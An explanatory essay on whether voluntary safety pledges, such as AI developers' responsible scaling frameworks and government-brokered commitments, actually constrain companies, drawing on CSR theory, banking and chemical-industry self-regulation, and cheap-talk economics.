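# Whether public safety commitments later constrain corporate conduct

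## What counts as a public commitment, and as being constrained by one

A public commitment, or pledge, is a company's published statement that it will or will not do something. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude AI models, promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive explained, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". As with a pledge in any industry, the question is whether the promise, while it stood, made the company do anything it would not have done anyway.

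Researchers who study organisations disagree about whether aspirational talk, meaning statements of ideals or goals that a company does not yet meet, constrains the company. Some argue that it can become binding, because staff and campaigners hold the company to its statements and its reputation comes to depend on meeting them. Others argue that such talk is easy to produce and takes the place of action.

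### Types of statement

Public statements about safety differ in how easily an outsider could tell that the company had gone against them. A risk statement, which warns the public that the company's own technology could cause serious harm, gives outsiders no promise to check. Amodei (2026) made one as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he wrote that AI would bring serious risks along with its benefits. Philip Morris made another in 1999, when it acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. Selling the product does not break a promise, though critics may think it is inconsistent with the warning.

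A general ideal is only a little easier to check, because managers can present almost any decision as serving an aim that broad. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since 1943, Johnson & Johnson's credo has put the company's responsibility to the people who use its products first.

Dated targets are different because they can be checked once the date arrives. McDonald's said in 2015 that its restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's target is harder to check, because jailbreaks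 are harder to count than eggs and Anthropic does the counting itself.

In a process promise, a company commits to following a procedure, whatever the result. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. American chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme promise to have outside auditors certify their safety management systems. Anyone can see whether a report or certificate exists, but its existence does not show that the product is safer. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not judge the outcomes. For some risk reports, the policy separately calls for outside experts to assess the reasoning and the level of risk.

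The last type is the conditional pledge, which has the form "if the system can do X, we will do Y before going on". Anthropic's pause promise took this form, as did the September 2020 pledge by nine vaccine makers not to seek approval for a Covid-19 vaccine until a large final-stage trial had shown it to be safe and effective. This type is in principle the easiest to check, because the company names both the event and its response in advance, but it can be checked only as well as the event can be tested for. The vaccine makers had an established kind of trial and a regulator to judge the result. AI developers have neither, and Anthropic (2026), explaining its rewritten policy, reported that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk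 was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

### The main AI documents

Most of AI companies' safety promises appear in two lists of commitments that governments arranged and in the frameworks the companies write for themselves. All of these documents mix several types of statement.

The White House secured the earlier list in 2023. Seven companies signed in July (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September, and Apple a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight commitments, which range from red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to research on society's greatest challenges. The companies said they intended to follow them until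 regulation on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then released, so a signatory whose models never exceeded that level had nothing to fulfil. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model. Neither text gave a criterion for success, so Wang and colleagues had to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies, whose average score was 53%.

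On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories included Chinese, Emirati and South Korean companies as well as the large American ones. AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains a dated target and a conditional pledge. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state in it the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

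The documents that the Seoul signatories promised are now called frontier safety frameworks. They are published sets of conditional pledges about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

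The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy shows how a threshold triggers a safeguard. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and put Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, on level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get help with catastrophic misuse from it.

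Anthropic undertook to test every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation the model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. The company intended the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that reached the warning point just after one test could therefore grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be below the dangerous level when tested.

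After a trigger, Anthropic would switch on the safeguards and continue training if they were ready, and otherwise stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, staff would write a better one and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay stopped until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

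In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level. The company judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could without human direction find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

### The counterfactual test

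A pledge constrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without the pledge. Nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise, so the number of promises kept is a poor measure of constraint.

Suppose two AI developers each promise to have outside experts test every new model before release. The first has done this for years, so it keeps its promise without changing what it does. The second has never allowed outside testing. To keep its promise, it hires a testing firm and has four of its next five models tested, but it releases the fifth untested to meet a deadline. The second company has broken its promise, but the promise still led it to have four models tested that otherwise would not have been.

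Anthropic's 2023 policy contains pledges that resemble each case. Its level 2 measures included a promise to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits, for each significant new model. The company had already published one for Claude 2, and it acknowledged that it had committed to many of the level 2 measures before, so keeping them is weak evidence that the policy constrained it. The promise to run tests every three months is better evidence of constraint, even though Anthropic missed it. The company admitted in October 2024 that it had exceeded the interval by three days, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work of lower quality. That reason suggests it would not have kept to a three-month schedule without the pledge.

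Other ways of estimating what a company would have done without its commitment also have weaknesses. One way is to ask the company. Anthropic, for example, says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Its staff are best placed to know, but they also have an interest in the answer. Another way is to compare companies. Wang and colleagues found that those that signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher, but more careful companies may simply have been quicker to sign. A third way is to compare conduct over time, but California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one today may be obeying the law rather than keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they have done about a commitment,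 for instance six months after making it, partly to clarify what they would have done without it.

Companies also hold back when no pledge obliges them to. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and denied that any particular safety or security risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the old policy had still been in force, many observers would probably have credited it with the delay. But Amodei had publicly called for an AI slowdown in September, and that call may have put pressure on him much as a formal pledge would.

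The test also picks up changes that nobody wanted. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the responsible scaling idea, said the earlier pledges created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. If he is right, the pledges did change the company's behavior, but partly in a way that made it less safe. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as whether one occurred.

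### Four fates of a pledge

Asking what happened to a pledge is simpler than asking whether it constrained anyone. There are four possible answers: the company kept it, missed it, revised it or forgot it.

Anthropic reports that it met its jailbreak target on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. When it set the target, it said it had a technical path in mind and was moderately confident of success, so the target was realistic but not certain to be met. Some companies clearly missed the Seoul deadline, which was the French summit in February 2025. In December of that year, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, still listed four of the sixteen original signatories as having published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

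Revision means openly changing a pledge instead of keeping or breaking it. It is the hardest outcome to judge, because a company that revises in time never has to break its word. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they publicly gave their reasons. Anthropic used the same formal process to lengthen a testing interval and, later, to remove its unconditional promise to pause. It made the second change before its models reached the levels at which it doubted it could comply alone. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). To tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or releases the company from an obligation, an outsider has to compare what the company would have owed under the old text and under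 the new one.

A company forgets a pledge when it neither reports on it nor withdraws it. The White House commitments were easy to forget from the start because nobody set up a way to monitor them. The government later rescinded the executive order on AI that followed them, but the commitments still stood when Wang and colleagues wrote. On the promise to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from them. Some of the 11 may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from companies that signed the pledge and then ignored it.

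## The case that aspirational talk can become binding

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that the gap between a company's stated ideals and its conduct can lead to improvement, though critics usually want the company to act on its words or drop them. The paper is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's efforts to treat society and the environment well. Once a company has announced an ideal, its employees and critics can hold it to a standard that it chose for itself. If it has announced none, critics have to argue from their own values, which its managers are free to reject.

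On this view, talk can lead to action even when a company falls short of its words, though it does not always do so. If this is right, it is too early to judge a pledge on the day a company publishes it, or even on the day the company first fails to meet it.

### A promise as an act

The argument starts from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), John Austin observed that people often do something by speaking. A priest who pronounces a couple married is marrying them, and it would be odd to ask whether his words are true. Austin distinguished between the words a speaker utters, the act the speaker performs in uttering them (the illocutionary act), and the effects on listeners (perlocutionary effects). He and his student John Searle classed statements that commit the speaker to a course of action as commissives, of which a promise is the strongest kind.

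Anthropic performed an illocutionary act, for example, when it published its pause promise in 2023. Anything that staff, customers or rivals then did because of the promise was a perlocutionary effect. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) criticises earlier researchers who, keen to show that talk is a kind of action, paid too little attention to the distance between the two. A promise is complete once an authorised person has made it in the right setting, and it remains a promise even if nobody acts on it. Its effects depend on other people, whom the speaker does not control.

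Searle also thought that a proper promise had to be sincere. Christensen and colleagues drop this condition because outsiders can rarely establish what a company's spokesperson thinks and because, in their view, a statement can succeed without being sincere. Their theory therefore goes further than the common-sense idea that companies keep the promises they mean. Managers might publish a pledge purely to improve the company's image and still be constrained by it later because other people took it seriously.

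Few CSR statements are promises in the strict sense. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" is one, but a declaration that sustainability is integral to a company's values commits it to little that anyone could check. Audiences may still treat such vague statements as promises. The oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" gave no target or date, yet it inspired many parodies and, according to Christensen and colleagues, increased pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels.

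### Hypocrisy as a normal condition

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen also build on the work of Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, which *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020) discusses at length. Brunsson regards hypocrisy as a normal result of facing incompatible demands. The public may want an oil company to stop drilling while its shareholders want it to continue, so the company speaks publicly in favour of stopping but keeps drilling. In his model, "talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". If a company sets up a council on gender equality, people may assume that somebody is dealing with the problem, which allows the company to put off acting on it.

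The paper by Christensen and his co-authors accepts that hypocrisy is often unavoidable, but argues that Brunsson considered too short a period. A statement that calms critics this year may give them an argument in five years if the company has done little to fulfil it. Christensen and his co-authors admit that events sometimes support Brunsson's view. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms have all declared their support for ending child slavery, but cheap West African cocoa still depended on child labour when the paper appeared. The dispute is therefore over whether early talk makes later action more or less likely.

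### From statement to conduct

Christensen and colleagues divide aspirational talk into four "modalities": exploration, formulation, implementation and evaluation. These can overlap and recur, but are easiest to follow in order, using the example of a hypothetical chocolate maker that wants to end child labour on the farms that supply it.

During exploration, employees discuss what the company might aim for. Nobody expects them to deliver anything yet, and the talk succeeds if it produces new ideas. A manager can suggest paying farmers twice the market price without having to find the money. Decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy without changing daily practice, can protect such talk for a while, since the sustainability department can work on the ideal while the cocoa buyers carry on as before. Exploration fails if participants never really join in or lose patience with discussions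 that lead nowhere.

During formulation, senior managers put the aspiration into words, and they have good reasons to keep it vague. If the chocolate maker says it will "build thriving cocoa communities", campaigners may think of schools while the finance director thinks of higher yields, and both can support it. But vague language can also make people cynical or lead them to see a meaning the company never intended, as happened with BP.

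If the statement ever constrains the company, it does so during implementation, which begins with publication. Once the chief executive has announced the aspiration in public, managers cannot easily dismiss it as an idea somebody once had. Other people then have to take it up. Journalists visit the farms, campaigners publish photographs of children at work, and employees who were proud of the announcement ask what the company is doing about it.

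All of them can now argue from the company's own words, which is how entrapment works. Managers who never thought the company was responsible for conditions on other people's farms have to explain why it said it was. Disowning the statement would be embarrassing, so they may look for some action to take instead. If they hire inspectors, change the purchasing rules and set money aside, the aspiration becomes part of the company's routine, and some employees' jobs depend on it.

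The process can break down if nobody pays attention. It needs critics who believe a company's words should matter, and so bother to quote its promises, but who doubt those promises enough to check them, which in the chocolate maker's case meant inspecting the farms. Companies can also wear out their audiences by making ever grander claims, a problem known in the paper as "aspirational inflation".

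Vague wording makes it easier for managers to agree on a pledge, but it leaves campaigners without a clear breach to point to once the pledge is being implemented, so the pledge may be harder to use against the company.

Evaluation begins when people ask whether the company did what it set out to do. A company that fell short may stay silent or deny it. It may also describe the project as unfinished, accept responsibility and promise to do better, or blame events outside its control, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause promise. In the paper's terms, such an explanation succeeds if the audience accepts it, and fails if people have heard it too often or no longer trust the company. Failure is more useful for making the pledge binding, because an excuse that everybody accepts also ends the pressure on the company. Public criticism of a weak excuse may force the company to pursue its aspiration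 again.

### The banks and the Equator Principles

The most detailed evidence that companies do follow this path comes from banking. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of lending to large projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched it in June 2003, after campaigners had attacked four of them. The Rainforest Action Network had targeted Citigroup over logging and fossil-fuel projects, and Friends of the Earth had targeted ABN AMRO over palm oil in Indonesia. By September 2011, 70 institutions had adopted the principles, which covered about 80% of international project lending.

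One campaigner told the researchers that a bank could sign up by "merely issuing a press release". Other interviewees, including a banker, described how signatories then avoided the rules, for example by inventing lower risk categories for difficult projects or relabelling a loan as ordinary corporate finance.

The researchers conducted 42 interviews with 34 people between 2009 and 2011, including bankers, campaigners, consultants and journalists. They also collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010 and coded nearly 4,000 passages by the story about the principles that each contained.

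In the early years, the banks mostly presented the standard as a success. They counted the institutions that had signed and explained why it made business sense. Campaigners replied that signing had changed little and that the banks should do what they had promised. Between 2007 and 2010, the banks kept advertising the standard's spread, but they also talked increasingly about putting it into practice, a subject previously raised mainly by campaigners. They described new internal procedures and promised to extend the principles to other kinds of lending. Over the same period, moderate campaigners softened their criticism, and some praised individual banks.

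The banks had presented the principles as an achievement, so they had to answer for how they applied them. Haack and colleagues call this pressure "moral entrapment." They use "creeping commitment" to describe how the banks then gradually took on more of what they had signed.

The interviews suggest how this happened inside the banks. To apply the principles, banks took on sustainability specialists, whom several interviewees compared to soldiers inside a Trojan horse. A consultant credited these specialists with new ideas well beyond project lending, such as carbon finance. The specialists met resistance from colleagues who saw the principles as a threat to business, and some specialists turned to the campaign groups for support.

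One campaigner said that the groups usually raised a demand, the banks resisted it, and some years later the banks proposed a much weaker version. A banker responsible for the principles gave a similar account, saying that colleagues who had once called greater transparency impossible were now beginning to accept it, and that the specialists had brought the campaigners' demands into the bank.

The study is good evidence that the banks changed what they said, but much weaker evidence that they changed what they financed, because the researchers analysed stories rather than loans. One campaign group complained that nobody knew whether a bank's decisions to finance 20 projects and turn down 66 others had improved anything in practice. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the criticism caused the change in the banks' talk, and say they have only tentative evidence that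 hypocrisy is temporary.

The effect of the words is also hard to separate from the effect of the campaigners. Campaigners had pushed the banks into adopting the principles, and in 2004 they founded BankTrack, a network of 36 groups, to monitor the banks' project lending. The same pressure might have produced the same reforms without any principles to quote. Campaigners also judged that the banks' commitment had not deepened much by 2020. That year BankTrack published two reports on whether banks and their clients were consulting affected communities and hearing their complaints, as the principles require. The Law Gazette discussed the reports under the heading "Compliance failures".

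### Interviews and case studies

Koep (2017) looked for the effects of aspirational talk on the people who produce it. *Investigating industry expert discourses on aspirational CSR communication* draws on 11 in-depth interviews with CSR managers and communication consultants. One executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to a summary by the study's publisher, Emerald. A commitment device binds a person's future self, as when a smoker gives a friend money to keep until he has quit. Similarly, a manager who fears that colleagues will cut a sustainability programme next year can make that harder by having the company announce it now. The interviews also revealed unease about public claims and a fear of failing to meet them. Christensen and colleagues take this as a sign that such claims make companies work harder.

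Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* is a longitudinal case study of how CSR aspirations become part of strategy documents and planning. Plans matter because an aspiration that never reaches them is unlikely to get a budget. Penttilä found that aspirations could shape an organisation's practices and routines by prompting it to reflect on itself. Talk and practice influenced each other repeatedly, which fits the theory better than a simple sequence from promise to fulfilment would.

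Livesey and Graham (2007) reached a stronger conclusion in an earlier study of Shell. According to *Timely Hypocrisy?*, they found that Shell's idealised talk about sustainable development forced the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to revise its actions.

Few empirical studies examine whether talk shapes practice. In her doctoral thesis, *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication* (2018), Koep described earlier research on the subject as exclusively conceptual. That was a slight overstatement, but in *Formative Perspectives on the Relation Between CSR Communication and CSR Practices* (2020), Schoeneborn, Morsing and Crane also found relatively few empirical studies. They named four exceptions, including the study of the banks and Koep's interviews.

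All these studies are qualitative, and none can show what the companies would have done without their public statements. That would require a comparison with similar companies that faced the same critics and said nothing. Koep's interviewees also earned their living from the kind of communication they were judging, which gave them a reason to believe that it works. The studies make it plausible that companies sometimes come to act on their statements in the way the theory describes, but they don't show how often this happens.

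### Entrapment among states

Political scientists have made a similar argument about governments. They could test part of it statistically because they had records of what many countries promised and did over many years.

In *The Community Trap* (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe when some of its members expected to lose by it. For decades the members had described their community as open to all European democracies, and the applicants and their supporters quoted this back to them. The reluctant members could not openly refuse without damaging their standing in the community, so they agreed. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. It can work on speakers who have not changed their minds, as long as they care about their reputation with the audience.

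Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer process in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their "spiral model", a government represses its opponents and, when foreigners criticise it, denies their right to do so. As the pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners. Later it accepts human rights norms as valid, and finally it follows them routinely.

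The concessions phase matters most for pledges. A government may adopt the language of rights only to relieve pressure, but doing so makes it harder to deny that rights apply to it and gives opponents at home something to quote. Case studies of eleven countries partly supported the model, though some of the governments had not moved beyond concessions.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui tested such commitments statistically in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found no sign that ratifying human rights treaties by itself made governments less repressive, and ratification was sometimes associated with worse conduct. However, governments tended to behave better where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. They called this the "paradox of empty promises": many governments signed treaties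 for show, but the growing legitimacy of human rights around the world helped campaigners pressure them.

Sceptics would expect the finding that ratification alone achieved nothing. The finding on campaigners fits what Christensen and colleagues say about the need for a critical audience. But it does not prove that the campaigners succeeded because they had treaties to quote, because citizens may find it easier to join international organisations where the government is already becoming less repressive.

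A company can also revise a pledge it wrote itself, as Anthropic did, whereas no government can rewrite a human rights treaty on its own. Critics can object to the revision, but their position is weaker than if the original promise were still in force.

### When talk binds and when it does not

Some researchers who accept the theory warn that aspirational talk can also make matters worse. Winkler, Etter and Castelló (2020), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, describe a vicious circle in which managers mainly persuade themselves, taking their own words as a sign of progress and disregarding people who disagree. Employees who see the gap between talk and practice grow cynical and disengage, so the company loses the people who might have pressed it to keep its promises.

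The same authors think that open dispute can prevent this. In their virtuous circle, the company allows people to contest its aspirations and treats opponents as legitimate, even when it cannot win them over. Employees and critics then have a reason to stay involved, because they can still influence what the company's words mean in practice. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how many companies end up in either circle. But it suggests that enthusiastic agreement inside a company is weak evidence that a pledge will bind.

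Delay is another test, because a company that misses its target can usually say it needs more time. *Timely Hypocrisy?* calls this "deferment" and argues that it has some value, since a company that makes excuses for a delay also admits what it ought to be doing. Its example is Nike, which ran a campaign for equality in sport and then faced complaints about unequal pay among its own workers. Nike gave grants for equality projects in local communities, and its chief executive promised to review salaries. The grants did nothing for the workers' pay, but Nike had again declared its support for equality, and critics could keep using that against it.

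The authors think critics should tolerate such gaps for a time, provided the company publicly justifies its delays, documents the steps it takes, including those that fail, and lets critics take part and hold it accountable along the way. They worry that without this tolerance, companies will stop announcing ideals for fear of being called hypocrites, which would leave critics with less to hold them to.

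These terms make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. The authors do not say how long a company may defer a promise before it counts as empty, and they think people will have to keep arguing about that case by case. A supporter of the theory can credit a company's words if it reforms, and can say that the audience was inattentive or that more time was needed if it does not.

A pledge will probably affect conduct more often when its wording is specific and outsiders can see what the company is doing. AI companies' pledges are at a disadvantage because outsiders see less of the work. Campaigners could visit a dam financed by a bank that had adopted the Equator Principles, but they cannot watch a company train a model or test it before release.

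## The case that cheap talk takes the place of action

Sceptics argue that a corporate pledge may leave a company's conduct unchanged while removing some of the pressure to improve it. Economists argue that a statement any company can easily make reveals little about the company making it. Organisation researchers have documented companies that announced policies, received credit for them and never carried them out. Political scientists add that a voluntary promise can weaken public demand for a law that would have achieved more.

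### What a free statement can reveal

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, the sender has information that the receiver needs for a decision affecting them both, and sends a message before the receiver decides. The receiver knows what the sender stands to gain and discounts the message accordingly, so the sender can convey more when their interests are closer.

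Suppose an AI company knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator thinks every score is equally likely. The regulator wants to give the company an amount of freedom equal to the score. The company always wants 0.1 more, and each side is worse off the further the regulator's decision is from what that side wants. The company cannot credibly report its exact score, because the regulator would expect it to exaggerate.

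The company can convey at most whether its model's score is above or below 0.3. A regulator who hears "below" grants 0.15, the average of the scores in that range, and one who hears "above" grants 0.65. A company whose model scores exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it is indifferent between the messages. Companies with lower scores do better by saying "below" and those with higher scores by saying "above", so both have reason to be honest. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more than its true score, no message would help the regulator.

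Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin give the example of a worker who knows her own ability and an employer who does not. Workers have reason to tell the truth if the able ones prefer a demanding job and the less able ones prefer an easy one. But if both groups prefer the demanding job, all of them will claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

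Careful and careless companies both seem to have reason to make safety pledges, much as strong and weak applicants may want the same job. Either kind of company benefits from a reputation for care, which may help it recruit staff, win customers and avoid strict regulation. If every company in an industry publishes the same free pledge and half of them are careful, an outsider who reads one pledge still has only an even chance of having found a careful company.

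Farrell and Rabin point out that some promises are believable because the speaker will want to keep them once others believe them. If an AI company announces that it will use a particular format for reporting security flaws, and others adopt the format in response, the company has good reason to use it too. A promise to stop training a dangerous model lacks this advantage because other people's belief in it doesn't reduce the revenue the company loses by stopping.

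### A worked example

Publishing a pledge nearly always carries some risk for a company, because somebody may notice if the company breaks it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much difference this risk makes.

If the company keeps the pledge, it loses C = 6, perhaps in delayed sales. If it breaks the pledge quietly, outsiders detect the breach with probability p, and the company then loses L = 20 in customers, staff and goodwill, so its expected loss is pL. It can also revise the pledge openly and lose R = 4 from bad publicity. It chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

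| Chance of detection (p) | Keep (C) | Break quietly (pL) | Revise (R) | Choice if revision is impossible | Choice if revision is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Break | Break |
| 0.25 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Break | Revise |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 4 | Keep | Revise |
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 | 4 | Keep | Revise |

If the company can't revise the pledge, the pledge binds only if 20p is greater than 6, so p must exceed 0.3. At p = 0.5, a breach costs 10 on average, so the company keeps the pledge. If the company can revise the pledge for 4, it does that instead.

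Better monitoring, which raises p, does not solve this problem. Once p exceeds 0.2, the company revises the pledge openly instead of breaking it secretly, but it still never keeps the pledge. A heavier penalty for breach has the same limitation. The pledge binds only if breaking it and revising it both cost more than keeping it, so with p = 0.5 the same company would keep a pledge that cost 3 to honor but revise one that cost 6.

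When the penalty for revising a promise is small, a company can also more easily publish one it doesn't mean. The company in the example never loses more than 4 by making the promise. If publishing it brings goodwill worth 5, the company gains even if it expects to abandon the promise. Outsiders do not know how much Anthropic lost by revising its pause promise, or how much it would have lost by keeping it.

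Share buybacks provide some evidence that detection matters. Investors usually welcome a company's announcement that it will buy back its own shares. Since 2004, American companies have had to disclose every quarter how many shares they have bought back. Michael Simkovic tracked 365 buybacks announced that year, each for 20 months. He found that companies completed substantially more of their announced purchases than in two studies of earlier years, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. The comparison fits the model, but other market conditions could also have changed between the periods.

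The model's main omission is the possibility that talk changes what managers want. It treats the company as a single decision-maker with fixed costs, whereas Christensen and colleagues expect a pledge to change the people and routines inside the company. Specialists like those the Equator Principles banks hired can make a pledge easier to keep, because the procedures already exist, and a breach easier to detect, because more people know about the pledge. They may also make the pledge harder to revise by objecting to changes. The model cannot show whether any of this happens, but it does show what has to change before a pledge that was once easy to abandon can bind.

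### Policies that companies announced and did not carry out

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might adopt a policy and then ignore it. Organisations depend on the approval of outsiders, who expect them to have certain rules and programmes, but those rules may get in the way of the work. An organisation can satisfy outsiders and carry on as before by keeping its formal rules separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They developed the idea from research on schools, which adopted standards in response to government and community demands with little effect on teaching.

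James Westphal and Edward Zajac later measured decoupling in large American companies. They began with long-term incentive plans, which pay executives for meeting performance goals over several years. Shareholders wanted these plans because they tied pay to the company's results, but chief executives had reason to dislike the risk to their income. Many boards adopted a plan and then granted little or nothing under it. Westphal and Zajac (2001) report in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* that companies made no grants at all under 54% of the plans.

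Westphal and Zajac (1994) found in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* that companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance were the most likely to adopt these plans without using them. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than later ones, which may have adopted them mainly to look respectable. If AI companies behave similarly, those that published safety frameworks after doing so became standard would be less likely to follow them.

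*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that share prices tended to rise when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Unused plans also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board, so the announcement took the place of action, as sceptics describe.

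When a company announced a plan, investors could not yet know whether it would make any grants. They may have priced in some chance that it would, so the market's reaction does not prove that they were gullible. But they still faced the problem that cheap-talk theory predicts, because companies made similar announcements whether or not they intended to use their plans, and investors could not tell which ones did.

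Westphal and Zajac's 2001 study examined buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Each plan stated how many shares the company could buy but not when, and the company did not have to buy any. They measured follow-through as the number of shares bought each year, divided by the number the company could still buy under the plan.

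Companies carried out less of their plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. Power was judged by four measures combined, including whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Companies also carried out less of their plans if they had left earlier plans unused, or if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had done so. Executives apparently learned from their own and others' experience that they could announce a policy without carrying it out.

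Buyback plans are weaker commitments than many safety pledges, since a company that authorises a purchase does not strictly promise to make it. The company may also have a good reason to change its mind. A study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000 found that companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through, according to the Illinois News Bureau. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who studies buybacks, warned of "cheap talk and empty promises" by struggling companies. But some of those companies may have meant to buy the shares and then run out of money, which in the worked example would mean that C rose after the announcement.

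### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The buyback and incentive studies concern promises to shareholders. The best-known test of a promise about safety and the environment is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which examines the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in October 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too.

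Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures, but not to cut pollution by a specific amount. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

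Economists would expect two problems with such a programme. Polluting companies may join to hide among cleaner ones (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once the programme protects them (moral hazard). Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the consequences of failure often fall on the whole industry rather than on the company responsible. In the worked example, this would reduce L, because the company that breaks its promise bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

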